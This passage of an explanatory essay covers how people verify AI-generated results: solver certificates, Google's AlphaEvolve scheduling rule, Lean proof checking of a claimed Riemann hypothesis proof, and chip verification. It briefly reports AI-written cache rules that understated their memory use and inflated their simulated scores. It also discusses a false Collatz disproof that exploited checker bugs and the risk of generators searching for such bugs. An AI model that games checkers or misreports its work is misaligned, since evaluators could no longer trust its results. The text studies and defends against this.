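A solver may report that a solution is optimal when it isn't. Most solvers round numbers to save time, and a small error can make a lower bound too high, so the solver discards the case containing the best solution. If rounding turned the café's lunch price into £90.01, the prices would appear to prove that every rota costs at least £780.08, although one costs £780. The checker that Applegate and colleagues built avoids this by adding and subtracting its stored prices exactly. It also corrects any prices that slightly break the rules, which makes the bound slightly lower.

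Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, looked for such errors in 1,786 optimisation problems. They had their solver record a proof that a separate program could check. They found that Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, wrongly claimed optimality nine times on four problems. They also found four wrong results from a version of the solver SCIP that is meant to avoid rounding errors. These errors are rare, but an evaluator cannot identify them from the solver's claim of optimality alone.

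Avoiding them meant solving fewer problems. The researchers solved 951 of the problems with Gurobi alone and 741 with their best method with proofs. Recording a proof typically added 11% to the running time, but checking it took nearly six times as long as solving the problem. The checker finished checking 712 of the 741 proofs within its ten-hour limit.

Pandey had more success checking 121 results about the smallest circuit for a given calculation. All of them passed once they had certificates or simple counting bounds, and checking took 1.9 times as long as solving. Since 2001, researchers have cut the best known size of the field's most studied circuit, part of a widely used encryption standard, from 108 components to 88. OpenAI's models helped set the latest record. But Pandey could only give a lower bound of 32, from simple counting, so nobody knows whether 88 is close to the best possible.

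### AlphaEvolve in Google's data centres

Google's data centres have to place computing jobs on machines as the jobs arrive, with no time to prove that each placement is optimal. The evaluator therefore has to judge the rule that places them. A machine that runs out of memory may still have idle processors that no job can use, and a good rule reduces this waste.

AlphaEvolve, the system that Wei cites, searched for a better rule. The technical paper, also called *AlphaEvolve*, gives the result. If a job would take a fraction *c* of a machine's free processors and a fraction *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is

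−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

The last two terms penalise imbalance. A job that needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory would use 20% of each on a machine with 10 processors and 20 gigabytes free, for a score of −2.4. On a machine with 20 processors and 5 gigabytes free, it would use 10% of the processors and 80% of the memory, for a score of about −9.0. The first machine therefore ranks higher. Placing the job on the second would leave 18 processors idle with only 1 gigabyte of memory free.

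Google scored candidate rules in a simulator that used past workloads, then tested the winner on recent workloads that had not been used in the search. It beat the existing rule, so Google installed it everywhere. Later measurements confirmed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The rule had been in use for over a year when Google DeepMind published *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It was also fairly safe to test because it only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine unable to run it.

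This is good evidence that the new rule beats the old one, but the 0.7% does not measure how far the new rule is from the optimum, and a better rule might recover far more. The simulator also had limits, because the rule considers only processors and memory, and past workloads cannot show how users might change their requests in response to a new scheduler. The measurements after installation therefore matter more than the simulated score.

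Other AI-written programs have exploited errors in a simulator. In *Vulcan*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Opus 4.5 for rules on what to remove from a cache, a small, fast store of data. Several rules, including the highest-scoring one, reported using 16 bytes of record-keeping memory per item but used up to 40. The simulator relied on the reported figure, so it let in more items than the cache could hold and overstated the rules' success. In a second experiment, one of ten rules contained a memory bug that testing never triggered. To prevent such problems, the researchers let the AI write only the function that ranks the options, much as Google had done.

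A large improvement may also reflect an easy comparison. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), an AI system looked for the best order for running database transactions. It cut the total time by 60% compared with the best known method, but only when it had the whole batch in advance. That method was designed for transactions whose details are not known beforehand, and in that setting the AI system only matched it. The simulator also assumed that every operation takes the same time.

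Long effort by experts cannot replace a lower bound either. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the logistics company FM Logistic improved its warehouse routing by 10.4%, although the previous routes were already heavily optimised. A failed search by an AI system also does not show that nothing better exists. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) compared 12 search procedures on five tasks, including a 100-city tour, and found that the best procedure depended on the task and the model. Giving three established search systems better starting points improved their results by 2% to 21%.

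### Rules that nobody wrote down

A proof of optimality applies only to the problem as entered. Pandey's program once had the wrong tables for one cipher, and its internal checks could not detect the error because they compared each circuit with those tables. Pandey found the mistake because the program's circuit had 134 components and a published one had 121.

Schedules are especially prone to this problem because they depend on people's preferences as well as on hard limits, like that of the teacher who cannot manage stairs. Two colleagues may refuse to work together, or a nurse may accept Sunday shifts but not three in a row. A human planner who starts from last year's rota keeps many of these arrangements without thinking about them, but a solver that starts from the written rules may break them all, even if that saves only £5.

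Customers who use AlphaEvolve have to write the scoring program themselves (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). One alternative is to learn the missing rules from what people do. In the same article, a vice president at the chemical company BASF says that several attempts to model its supply network failed, and that AlphaEvolve succeeded partly by copying the human decisions behind the company's daily operations. This is a customer testimonial in Google's own publicity. Copying decisions may capture sensible unwritten rules, but also old habits and mistakes.

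The evaluator can also show the schedule to the people who will work it, and turn their objections into rules. If the café's staff point out that closing up takes four people, not three, the old rota is no longer feasible, but the old lower bound still holds, because an extra rule can never make the cheapest rota cheaper. Four early and four late shifts cost £800, so the change adds at most £20, and the evening price of £20 shows that it adds exactly that. Relaxing a rule, however, can invalidate the bound. If the café needs only seven people at lunch, the £780 bound no longer holds, and a rota that was provably optimal may now be too expensive.

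## Can a proof that nobody has read be trusted?

People can trust a proof that nobody has read if a reliable program has checked every step and somebody has confirmed that it proves the intended theorem. Like the checker for the 85,900-city tour, the program needs no information about how anyone found the solution. Confirming the theorem is harder to delegate to a program, because the program checks only whether the proof establishes the statement it was given, not whether that statement expresses the intended theorem.

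### How Lean checks a proof

An ordinary mathematical proof skips steps that the author expects readers to fill in. A *formal proof* spells out every step in a computer language, down to the basic rules of logic, so that a *proof checker* can accept or reject each one. Writing one used to be very slow. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that it took about 20 person-years to formally prove the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres. AI systems are much faster. Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, largely on its own, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

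Claude wrote that proof in Lean, the most popular language among mathematicians for this purpose. A theorem in Lean needs definitions, a statement and a proof. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even:

- The *definition* fixes what "even" means. A whole number *n* is even if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k*.
- The *statement* is that for all whole numbers *m* and *n*, if both are even, then *m* + *n* is even.
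- The *proof* takes the numbers *a* and *b* for which *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*. Since 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), the number *a* + *b* can serve as the *k* in the definition.

Lean's small trusted core, the *kernel*, checks that *a* + *b* is a whole number, that each equation follows from a rule or an earlier theorem, and that the result exactly matches the statement being proved. If the proof used *a* × *b* instead, the kernel would reject it.

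People and AI systems rarely write out all these steps. They give short commands, which a larger program expands into a full proof. Bugs in that program do no harm as long as the kernel rejects any faulty proofs that result. The formal proof serves as the certificate and the kernel as the checker, as in a certifying algorithm.

*Axioms* are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, including one that lets a mathematician pick an element from any nonempty collection. Authors can add more, so an evaluator should use Lean to list the axioms that a proof uses. The list also reveals unfinished work, because authors can fill a gap with the word "sorry", which Lean treats as an extra axiom.

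Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library with over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors. Experts review its definitions, and many later theorems depend on them, so someone would probably have noticed a serious mistake.

A flaw in Lean's logic would undermine all of these theorems. Logicians cannot rule this out, since Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. But they can compare Lean with set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that Lean can establish exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as standard set theory can with the added assumption that infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size exist. Set theorists have studied such assumptions for decades without finding a contradiction,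 so bugs in the software are a more realistic worry than a flaw in the logic.

### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions in the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). An evaluator should ask them before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in ordinary mathematical language?
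2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can fail to match the intended one. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. An author might write in Lean that *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* ≠ *c<sup>n</sup>* for all natural numbers with *n* at least 3. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>. The statement still compiles, because Lean requires only that it make grammatical sense.

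The mistake does little harm if the generator has to prove the statement, since no valid proof exists. It matters more if the generator may also refute the statement, as in the benchmark of Erdős problems. A generator could then "refute" Fermat's Last Theorem by setting all three variables to zero. A mistake that makes a statement true but far too easy is just as dangerous, because the proof is valid and nothing looks wrong.

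To compile the code, Lean has to process every file and run the kernel on the proofs, which can require powerful hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of its Fermat proof, Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. On the first attempt, Buzzard had put the code in a *sandbox*, an area isolated from the rest of the computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also advises checking that the build includes the file with the main theorem, since a build can succeed without it.

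Code that compiles may still prove something other than it appears to. Lean lets authors change its notation, so a familiar-looking statement can mean something else. Code can even add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the reader, and places AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed among the malicious. It describes four checks of increasing strength:

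| Check | What it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Two blue ticks in the editor | Gaps in the theorem's own proof | Gaps in earlier results that it uses |
| List of axioms | Gaps anywhere in the proof, and added assumptions | Theorems that bypassed the kernel |
| Replay of the stored proofs through the kernel | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | Code that changes the meaning of the statement or damages the computer |
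| Comparator, run with several kernels | Changed statements and definitions, malicious code, and bugs in some of the kernels | A wrong statement in the evaluator's own file, or a bug that affects every kernel |

Comparator is a program that lets an evaluator judge a proof from an untrusted source without reading the file that contains it. The evaluator writes a *challenge* file containing the statement without a proof, and the generator submits a file containing the statement and its proof. Comparator builds the generator's file in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as data. It then checks that the statements in the two files match, including every definition they use, and runs the kernels on the exported data, where malicious code in the generator's file cannot affect them.

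### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Hadamard matrix in August, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. The hypothesis, formulated by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers and takes complex numbers as input. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. This implies the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

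Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. When so few are right, a weak check is nearly useless. If one claim in a thousand were right and a check passed 1% of the wrong ones, about ten wrong proofs would pass for every right one.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the code at ten seconds a line, 40 hours a week, would take about 23 years.

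Andrew Sutherland of MIT started checking the code the same day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives these results for the Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems as of 22:05 UTC. Nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean are proof checkers separate from Lean's official kernel.

| Check | Result | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the code | All 175,187 modules (files) compiled without errors | The code is complete |
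| Listing the axioms | Only Lean's three standard axioms | The proof has no gaps or added assumptions |
| Comparing the Mathlib files with the official copies | All 8,322 identical | Nobody had altered Mathlib's definitions |
| Replaying every module through Lean's kernel | All 175,187 accepted | No theorem had bypassed the kernel |
| Running nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds, on 80 threads | A second checker agrees |
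| Running con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds, on 64 threads | A third checker agrees |
| Comparing statements with con-leche | All five match | The code proves the intended statements |
| Running lean4lean on every module | All 175,187 accepted, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps | A fourth checker agrees |

Comparator and the official kernel's check of the exported proof were still running. Con-ron, another checker, had declined to give a verdict because the version supplied with Lean did not support one construction in the proof. An older copy of con-leche had also declined. A checker that declines has neither found an error nor confirmed the proof.

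The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed full confidence in the proof and reported that it satisfied all four of Buzzard's criteria. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. The official kernel and con-ron had accepted that export, and Comparator had confirmed the statement. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which also finished without errors on 21 November.

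Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the family of models that had helped write the proof. Sutherland published the exported proof along with the logs and instructions, so anyone with a 64-thread machine and 50 gigabytes of memory can run con-leche on it in under four minutes. Otherwise, everyone would have to rely on Claude's report of the results, which would be a serious weakness.

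Nobody had read the whole proof, but people had read the statement. It is one line in Mathlib: if zeta is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows what each condition does by removing it. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement is false, because zeta is zero at −2.

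The exception for 1 is stranger, because zeta has no value there. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one, about −0.977. The first version of the statement lacked this exception, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If Mathlib had assigned 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Since the value isn't 0, the exception makes no difference, and Lean can prove this too.

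Of the four related theorems, one is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis and three are about Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are similar to the zeta function. One theorem covers zeros whose real part is greater than 0 and less than 1. Changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would make it false, because some of these functions have zeros with a real part of exactly 0. All the statements together take about twenty lines, though they depend on Mathlib's definitions.

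On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reports that Comparator confirmed the statements and that six kernels accepted the shorter proof. However, this proof uses a different version of Mathlib, in which some underlying definitions have changed. According to Artificial Wasteland, Sutherland has not formally checked that the statements in the two proofs are equivalent, though they read the same.

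### Statements that are missing or hard to read

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because experts had already vetted its statement. OpenAI's October release, which included the results on 372 open problems, consisted of 722 papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Buzzard's Xena post estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code does not even state the main theorem, so Lean cannot have checked it.

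One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality. Its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, and had only supplied it to go with the paper. Buzzard suspects that some of the formalisations were unfinished when the company published them.

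OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. A formal proof of the same claims could not have contained that error, so the retractions favour formalisation. They don't show how error rates compare between papers with and without Lean code, because readers may not have examined both groups equally closely. Buzzard notes that nobody has yet checked many of the papers that do have code against all four questions, though he has no reason to expect them to fail.

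A statement can also be too long for anyone to check easily. The Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs concepts that Mathlib does not yet define. One attempt to state it in Lean, without a proof, relies on more than 10,000 additional lines of code.

Axiom, an AI company, has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-written Lean, and about 5,600 of those contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the fact that Axiom's code proves the statement is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

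That evidence covers only some mistakes. A wrong definition that left a group off the list would make the theorem false, so no valid proof could exist. But a wrong definition that let in too many groups would make the theorem easier to prove. In the extreme case, an entry that accidentally described every finite simple group would make the theorem true but worthless. Somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines or replace them with definitions that people have already vetted.

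### When Lean proves the theorem a different way

An evaluator who has a paper and a Lean proof of its main theorem cannot assume that Lean has checked the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>, which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1).

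They asked ChatGPT to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. ChatGPT replaced the incorrect factors with the correct ones, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. It published a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the paper and the Lean proof differ.

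One difference between the paper and the Lean code is in an estimate about derivatives, which measure how quickly a function changes. To control the first *m* derivatives of one function, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5. The Lean theorem needs a stronger assumption, so it proves less than the paper claims. The other difference is in a bound involving pressure. The Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

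Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not say the paper is wrong. The differences between the paper and the Lean proof matter to someone who wants to use a particular step. For example, a mathematician who borrows the paper's estimate with *m* + 4 derivatives cannot cite the Lean proof to support it.

We should expect such differences because of how an AI system usually formalises a proof. It revises the code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and Lean does not compare the code with the paper. If the paper's argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

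Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical language is, in general, even harder than the halting problem. Like Turing's result, this does not rule out judging a single case, such as one paper and its code. They did this for two passages with ChatGPT's help, though they describe the manual checking as delicate and very time-consuming. Alpöge's release avoided the problem because it had no written proof to compare.

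### A false proof that two checkers accepted

Take any positive whole number. If it is even, halve it, and if it is odd, triple it and add 1. The Collatz conjecture is that repeating this always leads to 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean, produced with the help of AI. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the disproof, but it was wrong.

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes that the kernel had failed to check part of certain definitions, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the same bug could have yielded a "proof" of any statement. Nanoda did make the check that the kernel lacked, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week out of date and had a separate bug, which its developers had already fixed. The false proof passed both checkers because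 it used both bugs.

Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the disproof exploited a nanoda bug so soon after the bug was discovered, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of that bug.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, objects that Lean stores a complete copy of every proof so that other programs can recheck it. In his experience, no independent checker had ever caught a false proof that got past a system's own kernel. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare does not work either.

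Paulson proposes a smaller kernel. In systems such as HOL Light, only the kernel can create a theorem, so the system does not need to store proofs. Outside the kernel, developers build more complicated features from a few basic principles, and a mistake there cannot produce a false theorem. Lean puts more of these features in the kernel, which saves work but creates more places for bugs. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had such bugs too.

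De Moura argues that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, one of them out of date. De Moura also reports that an OpenAI researcher used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search Lean's kernel for more bugs. The system found several, and nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, though the bugs were found through a deliberate search and not through false proofs that people had believed.

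Stored proofs have another advantage that Paulson's comparison leaves out. The exported Riemann proof takes up 61.6 gigabytes, but people could check it without running any of Alpöge's code.

Adding checkers helps less when they share mistakes. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied the method for handling those definitions. Even checkers with unrelated bugs give less protection against a generator that looks for those bugs. If two checkers each independently missed one wrong proof in a thousand, both would miss only one in a million. But a generator that can run both checkers before submitting can keep trying until a proof passes both, and training on accepted proofs would reward it for finding such bugs.

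So far this last worry is theoretical. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to. He adds that in some cases people had only made it look as though an agent was cheating. Still, models have become very good at finding such bugs, and longer proofs leave more room to hide one.

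### Checkers with proofs of their own

Breitner considers the real solution to be verified checkers, which come with a proof that they cannot accept a proof of a false statement. On 30 July, five days after the Collatz disproof appeared, Breitner asked Claude to build something less ambitious, a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, and Breitner eventually abandoned it.

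Con-leche, its successor, has a proof that covers the checking method as a whole, so it does not have to justify every step. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted consistently in set theory, which rules out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz disproof. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using fewer instructions than the official kernel.

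The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and a bug in Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof, could in principle have let a mistake through. The software that turns con-leche into a running program might also have bugs. To guard against those, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the new version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. Evaluators can run both versions, and a bug in Lean's software is unlikely to appear in Rust's as well.

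In October 2026, Lean began shipping with four proof checkers, con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and one command runs them all. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of proof checkers, had 36 of them by December. It also includes invalid proofs, and it ranks checkers first by how many of these they accept. This tests directly for false acceptances, but only with tricks that somebody has thought of.

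The size of AI-written proofs is becoming a problem. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines of Lean and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and writes that the current way of running external checkers cannot handle that much code. If checking a proof several times takes too much computation, evaluators may have to go back to trusting a single kernel.

### Truth and understanding

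In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that the checks on the Riemann proof miss something essential, because a proof must also be intelligible and shareable and give people insight. They value proofs because a mathematician can, in principle, go through one alone and see that the theorem is true without trusting anyone. A mathematician cannot do this with seventeen million lines of Lean.

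Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, says in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results Lean has verified but regards this belief as basically an appeal to authority. On this view, mathematicians do not know a theorem is true until they have studied the proof and convinced themselves.

Hales values mathematics above all for its consistency and reliability, and a formal proof supports both. Torres recounts that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expected the Riemann proof to hold up because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. Aaronson also expected that the code would not satisfy mathematicians and that extracting its ideas would take years.

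For an evaluator who has to decide whether a theorem is true, Hales and Aaronson have the better case. De Toffoli and Duede themselves note that written proofs often have gaps and small mistakes, and that the standard explanation for why they still work is that somebody could formalise them. Most mathematicians also rely on specialists for results outside their own field. Trusting Lean is an appeal to authority too, but a stranger can rerun the checker in a few minutes, while repeating a specialist's reading may take months.

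Somebody still has to understand the definitions well enough to know what the theorem means. Mathematicians also want methods they can apply to other problems, which a checker's verdict does not supply. According to Torres, Terence Tao describes AI-assisted results by how well people have "digested" them, and places the Riemann proof at the undigested end.

People have begun to make the proof easier to understand. The short version would take about five weeks to read at ten seconds a line, and far longer to follow. Sernau's team also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines, and Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The 22 November draft reduces the proof's main inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but does not fully prove any of them.

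## How are chip designs checked when engineers cannot follow them?

Engineers check a chip design by simulating it, comparing its circuits with a trusted version, testing its layout against the factory's rules and measuring the finished chip. None of these checks requires anyone to understand why the design works, so they apply equally to designs by people and AI systems. No single program can settle whether a chip will work, as a proof checker can settle whether a theorem is true, because the chip has to compute the right answers and also be possible to manufacture.

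A chip design usually starts as text in a hardware language such as Verilog. Software turns the text into a network of *gates*, tiny components that combine signals of 0 and 1, then places the gates and routes the wires between them. Correcting a mistake after the chip is made is slow and expensive.

### Simulation and the Pentium bug

In simulation, a program works out what the design would do with a given input, and engineers compare the result with the right answer. A wrong result proves that there is an error in the design or the model, but a design can pass this test and still fail on other inputs.

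Engineers cannot test every input. A circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another can receive 2<sup>128</sup> different pairs, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. At a billion pairs a second, testing them all would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years. Engineers therefore test random inputs and cases that often cause trouble, such as zero and the largest possible number. This works well for errors that affect many inputs. If a circuit is wrong on one input in a thousand, 10,000 random tests will almost certainly reveal it.

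Intel's 1993 Pentium processor had a much rarer error. It divided numbers by a method like long division, looking up each digit of the answer in a table built into the chip. Five of the table's 1,066 entries were missing, so the chip read a 0 where it should have read a 2. By Intel's account, a script had failed to copy the five entries into the design, and nobody compared the copy with the original. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give about 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374.

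Few divisions reached the missing entries. By one estimate, dividing two random numbers gave a wrong answer about once in nine billion times. Ten million random tests would have had a 1 in 900 chance of finding the error. A 95% chance would have required about 27 billion tests, which would take ten months at a thousand tests per second.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, found the error in 1994 while adding up the reciprocals of prime numbers. The totals from a new Pentium computer disagreed with earlier ones, and Nicely spent months ruling out other causes before blaming the processor. By then Intel had found the bug itself but had not told the public. It first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed one, then relented in December and offered them to everyone. It set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

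The bug made chip companies much more willing to pay for mathematical proof. Intel's rival AMD worked with logicians who used a theorem prover to show that the division program of its K5 processor was correct. Randal Bryant of Carnegie Mellon University showed that formally checking a single step of the Pentium's division would have exposed the bad table entries. By the Core i7 processor in 2008, Intel was checking the part of the processor that does arithmetic mainly by formal proof, which replaced much of its simulation.

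### Equivalence checking

*Equivalence checking* is the most common kind of formal check on circuits. It proves that two circuits give the same output for every possible input, without trying the inputs one by one. It has three steps:

1. Feed the same inputs to both circuits.
2. Add a gate that outputs 1 whenever the two circuits disagree.
3. Ask a solver to find any input that makes this gate output 1.

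If the solver finds such an input, engineers have an example of the error. If it proves that none exists, the circuits are equivalent.

Suppose an engineer has a trusted circuit that computes NOT (*a* AND *b*), and an AI system proposes replacing it with (NOT *a*) OR (NOT *b*). The table also includes a faulty proposal that uses AND instead of OR.

| *a* | *b* | NOT (*a* AND *b*) | (NOT *a*) OR (NOT *b*) | (NOT *a*) AND (NOT *b*) |
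|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table is enough to compare circuits with two inputs, but a table for two 64-bit numbers would need 2<sup>128</sup> rows. A solver instead uses the logic of the gates to check whether the circuits can ever disagree. To disagree, one circuit must output 0 while the other outputs 1. But either circuit outputs 0 only if *a* and *b* are both 1, and in that case the other also outputs 0. This contradiction proves that the trusted circuit and the replacement always agree. For the faulty proposal, the solver would return an input on which the circuits differ, such as *a* = 1, *b* = 0.

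The solver can fail on large circuits, and circuits that multiply numbers are notoriously hard. Engineers make the problem easier by cutting both circuits at matching points and comparing them piece by piece. If the solver still runs out of time, the evaluator does not know whether the circuits match. As in scheduling, many solvers can also record a proof for a separate program to check.

Comparing a circuit with a trusted one cannot reveal an error that both contain. If the Pentium's design text had already lacked the five table entries, gates that matched the text perfectly would have had the same bug.

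### Layout checks and measurement

A chip can be bad even if its network of gates is correct, so programs also check its layout. The factory supplies *design rules*, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between two wires, and one program tests every shape in the layout against them. Another program determines which circuit the shapes would form and compares it with the intended one.

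A third program adds up delays. If a chip runs at two billion cycles a second, a signal has half a nanosecond to arrive. A signal that needs 0.55 nanoseconds will be late, and the chip may read the wrong value. These checks cover the whole layout, which no engineer could inspect by eye, but they rely on the factory's rules and delay estimates. They also don't test whether the circuit computes the right function, so a Pentium with an incomplete table could pass them all.

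Engineers check those estimates by measuring the finished chip. A real chip also runs far faster than a simulation, so they can try many more inputs. The factory has to test every copy, because a speck of dust can ruin one chip and leave its neighbour intact. Engineers can still test only some of the possible inputs, temperatures and voltages, and they cannot wait ten years to see how a chip ages before selling it.

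### Wireless chips that nobody can explain

Wireless chips contain metal shapes that filter, split or radiate high-frequency signals. Engineers usually start with a familiar shape, such as a coil, and adjust its dimensions until it does roughly what they need. In December 2024, Karahan, Liu and colleagues at Princeton University and IIT Madras argued in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* that starting from familiar shapes limits what engineers can find. Their method starts from the required behaviour and works backwards to a shape.

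Karahan and colleagues' method treats a patch of the chip as a grid of tiny squares, each either metal or empty. Even a grid of 20 by 20 squares has about 10<sup>120</sup> possible patterns, too many to simulate one by one. Instead, a neural network predicts how a pattern will behave, and a search uses the predictions to find one that meets the engineer's requirements. According to *Does This Count as Alien Technology?*, the method can design filters, resonators, power splitters and antennas. The researchers report that it takes minutes, and they also used it to design complete circuits, in which the metal shapes work together with transistors.

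The resulting shapes look random. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work at Princeton, said that humans cannot really understand them but that they can work better.

An engineer who doesn't understand a metal pattern chosen with a neural network can still check it. A full physics simulation can test the pattern without relying on the network's prediction, and a laboratory can build it, send in signals at many frequencies and record what comes out. These measurements reveal a great deal if the pattern has no transistors. Doubling the input signal then doubles the output, and the response usually changes gradually with frequency, so closely spaced measurements are unlikely to miss a sudden change. The Pentium's divider was much harder to test this way because it could be right for one pair of numbers and wrong for a neighbouring pair. Adding transistors also makes testing harder, since an amplifier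 may behave differently with a strong signal than with a weak one.

Laboratory measurements cover only the chips and conditions tested. The next batch may have slightly thicker metal, or a nearby circuit may interfere with the signal. An engineer can use theory to predict how thicker metal will affect a coil, and so decide what to test. With a shape that nobody understands, the engineer has to simulate or measure each change, and may not think of the one that matters. If the chip fails, it is also harder to tell which part of the shape to alter.

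### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

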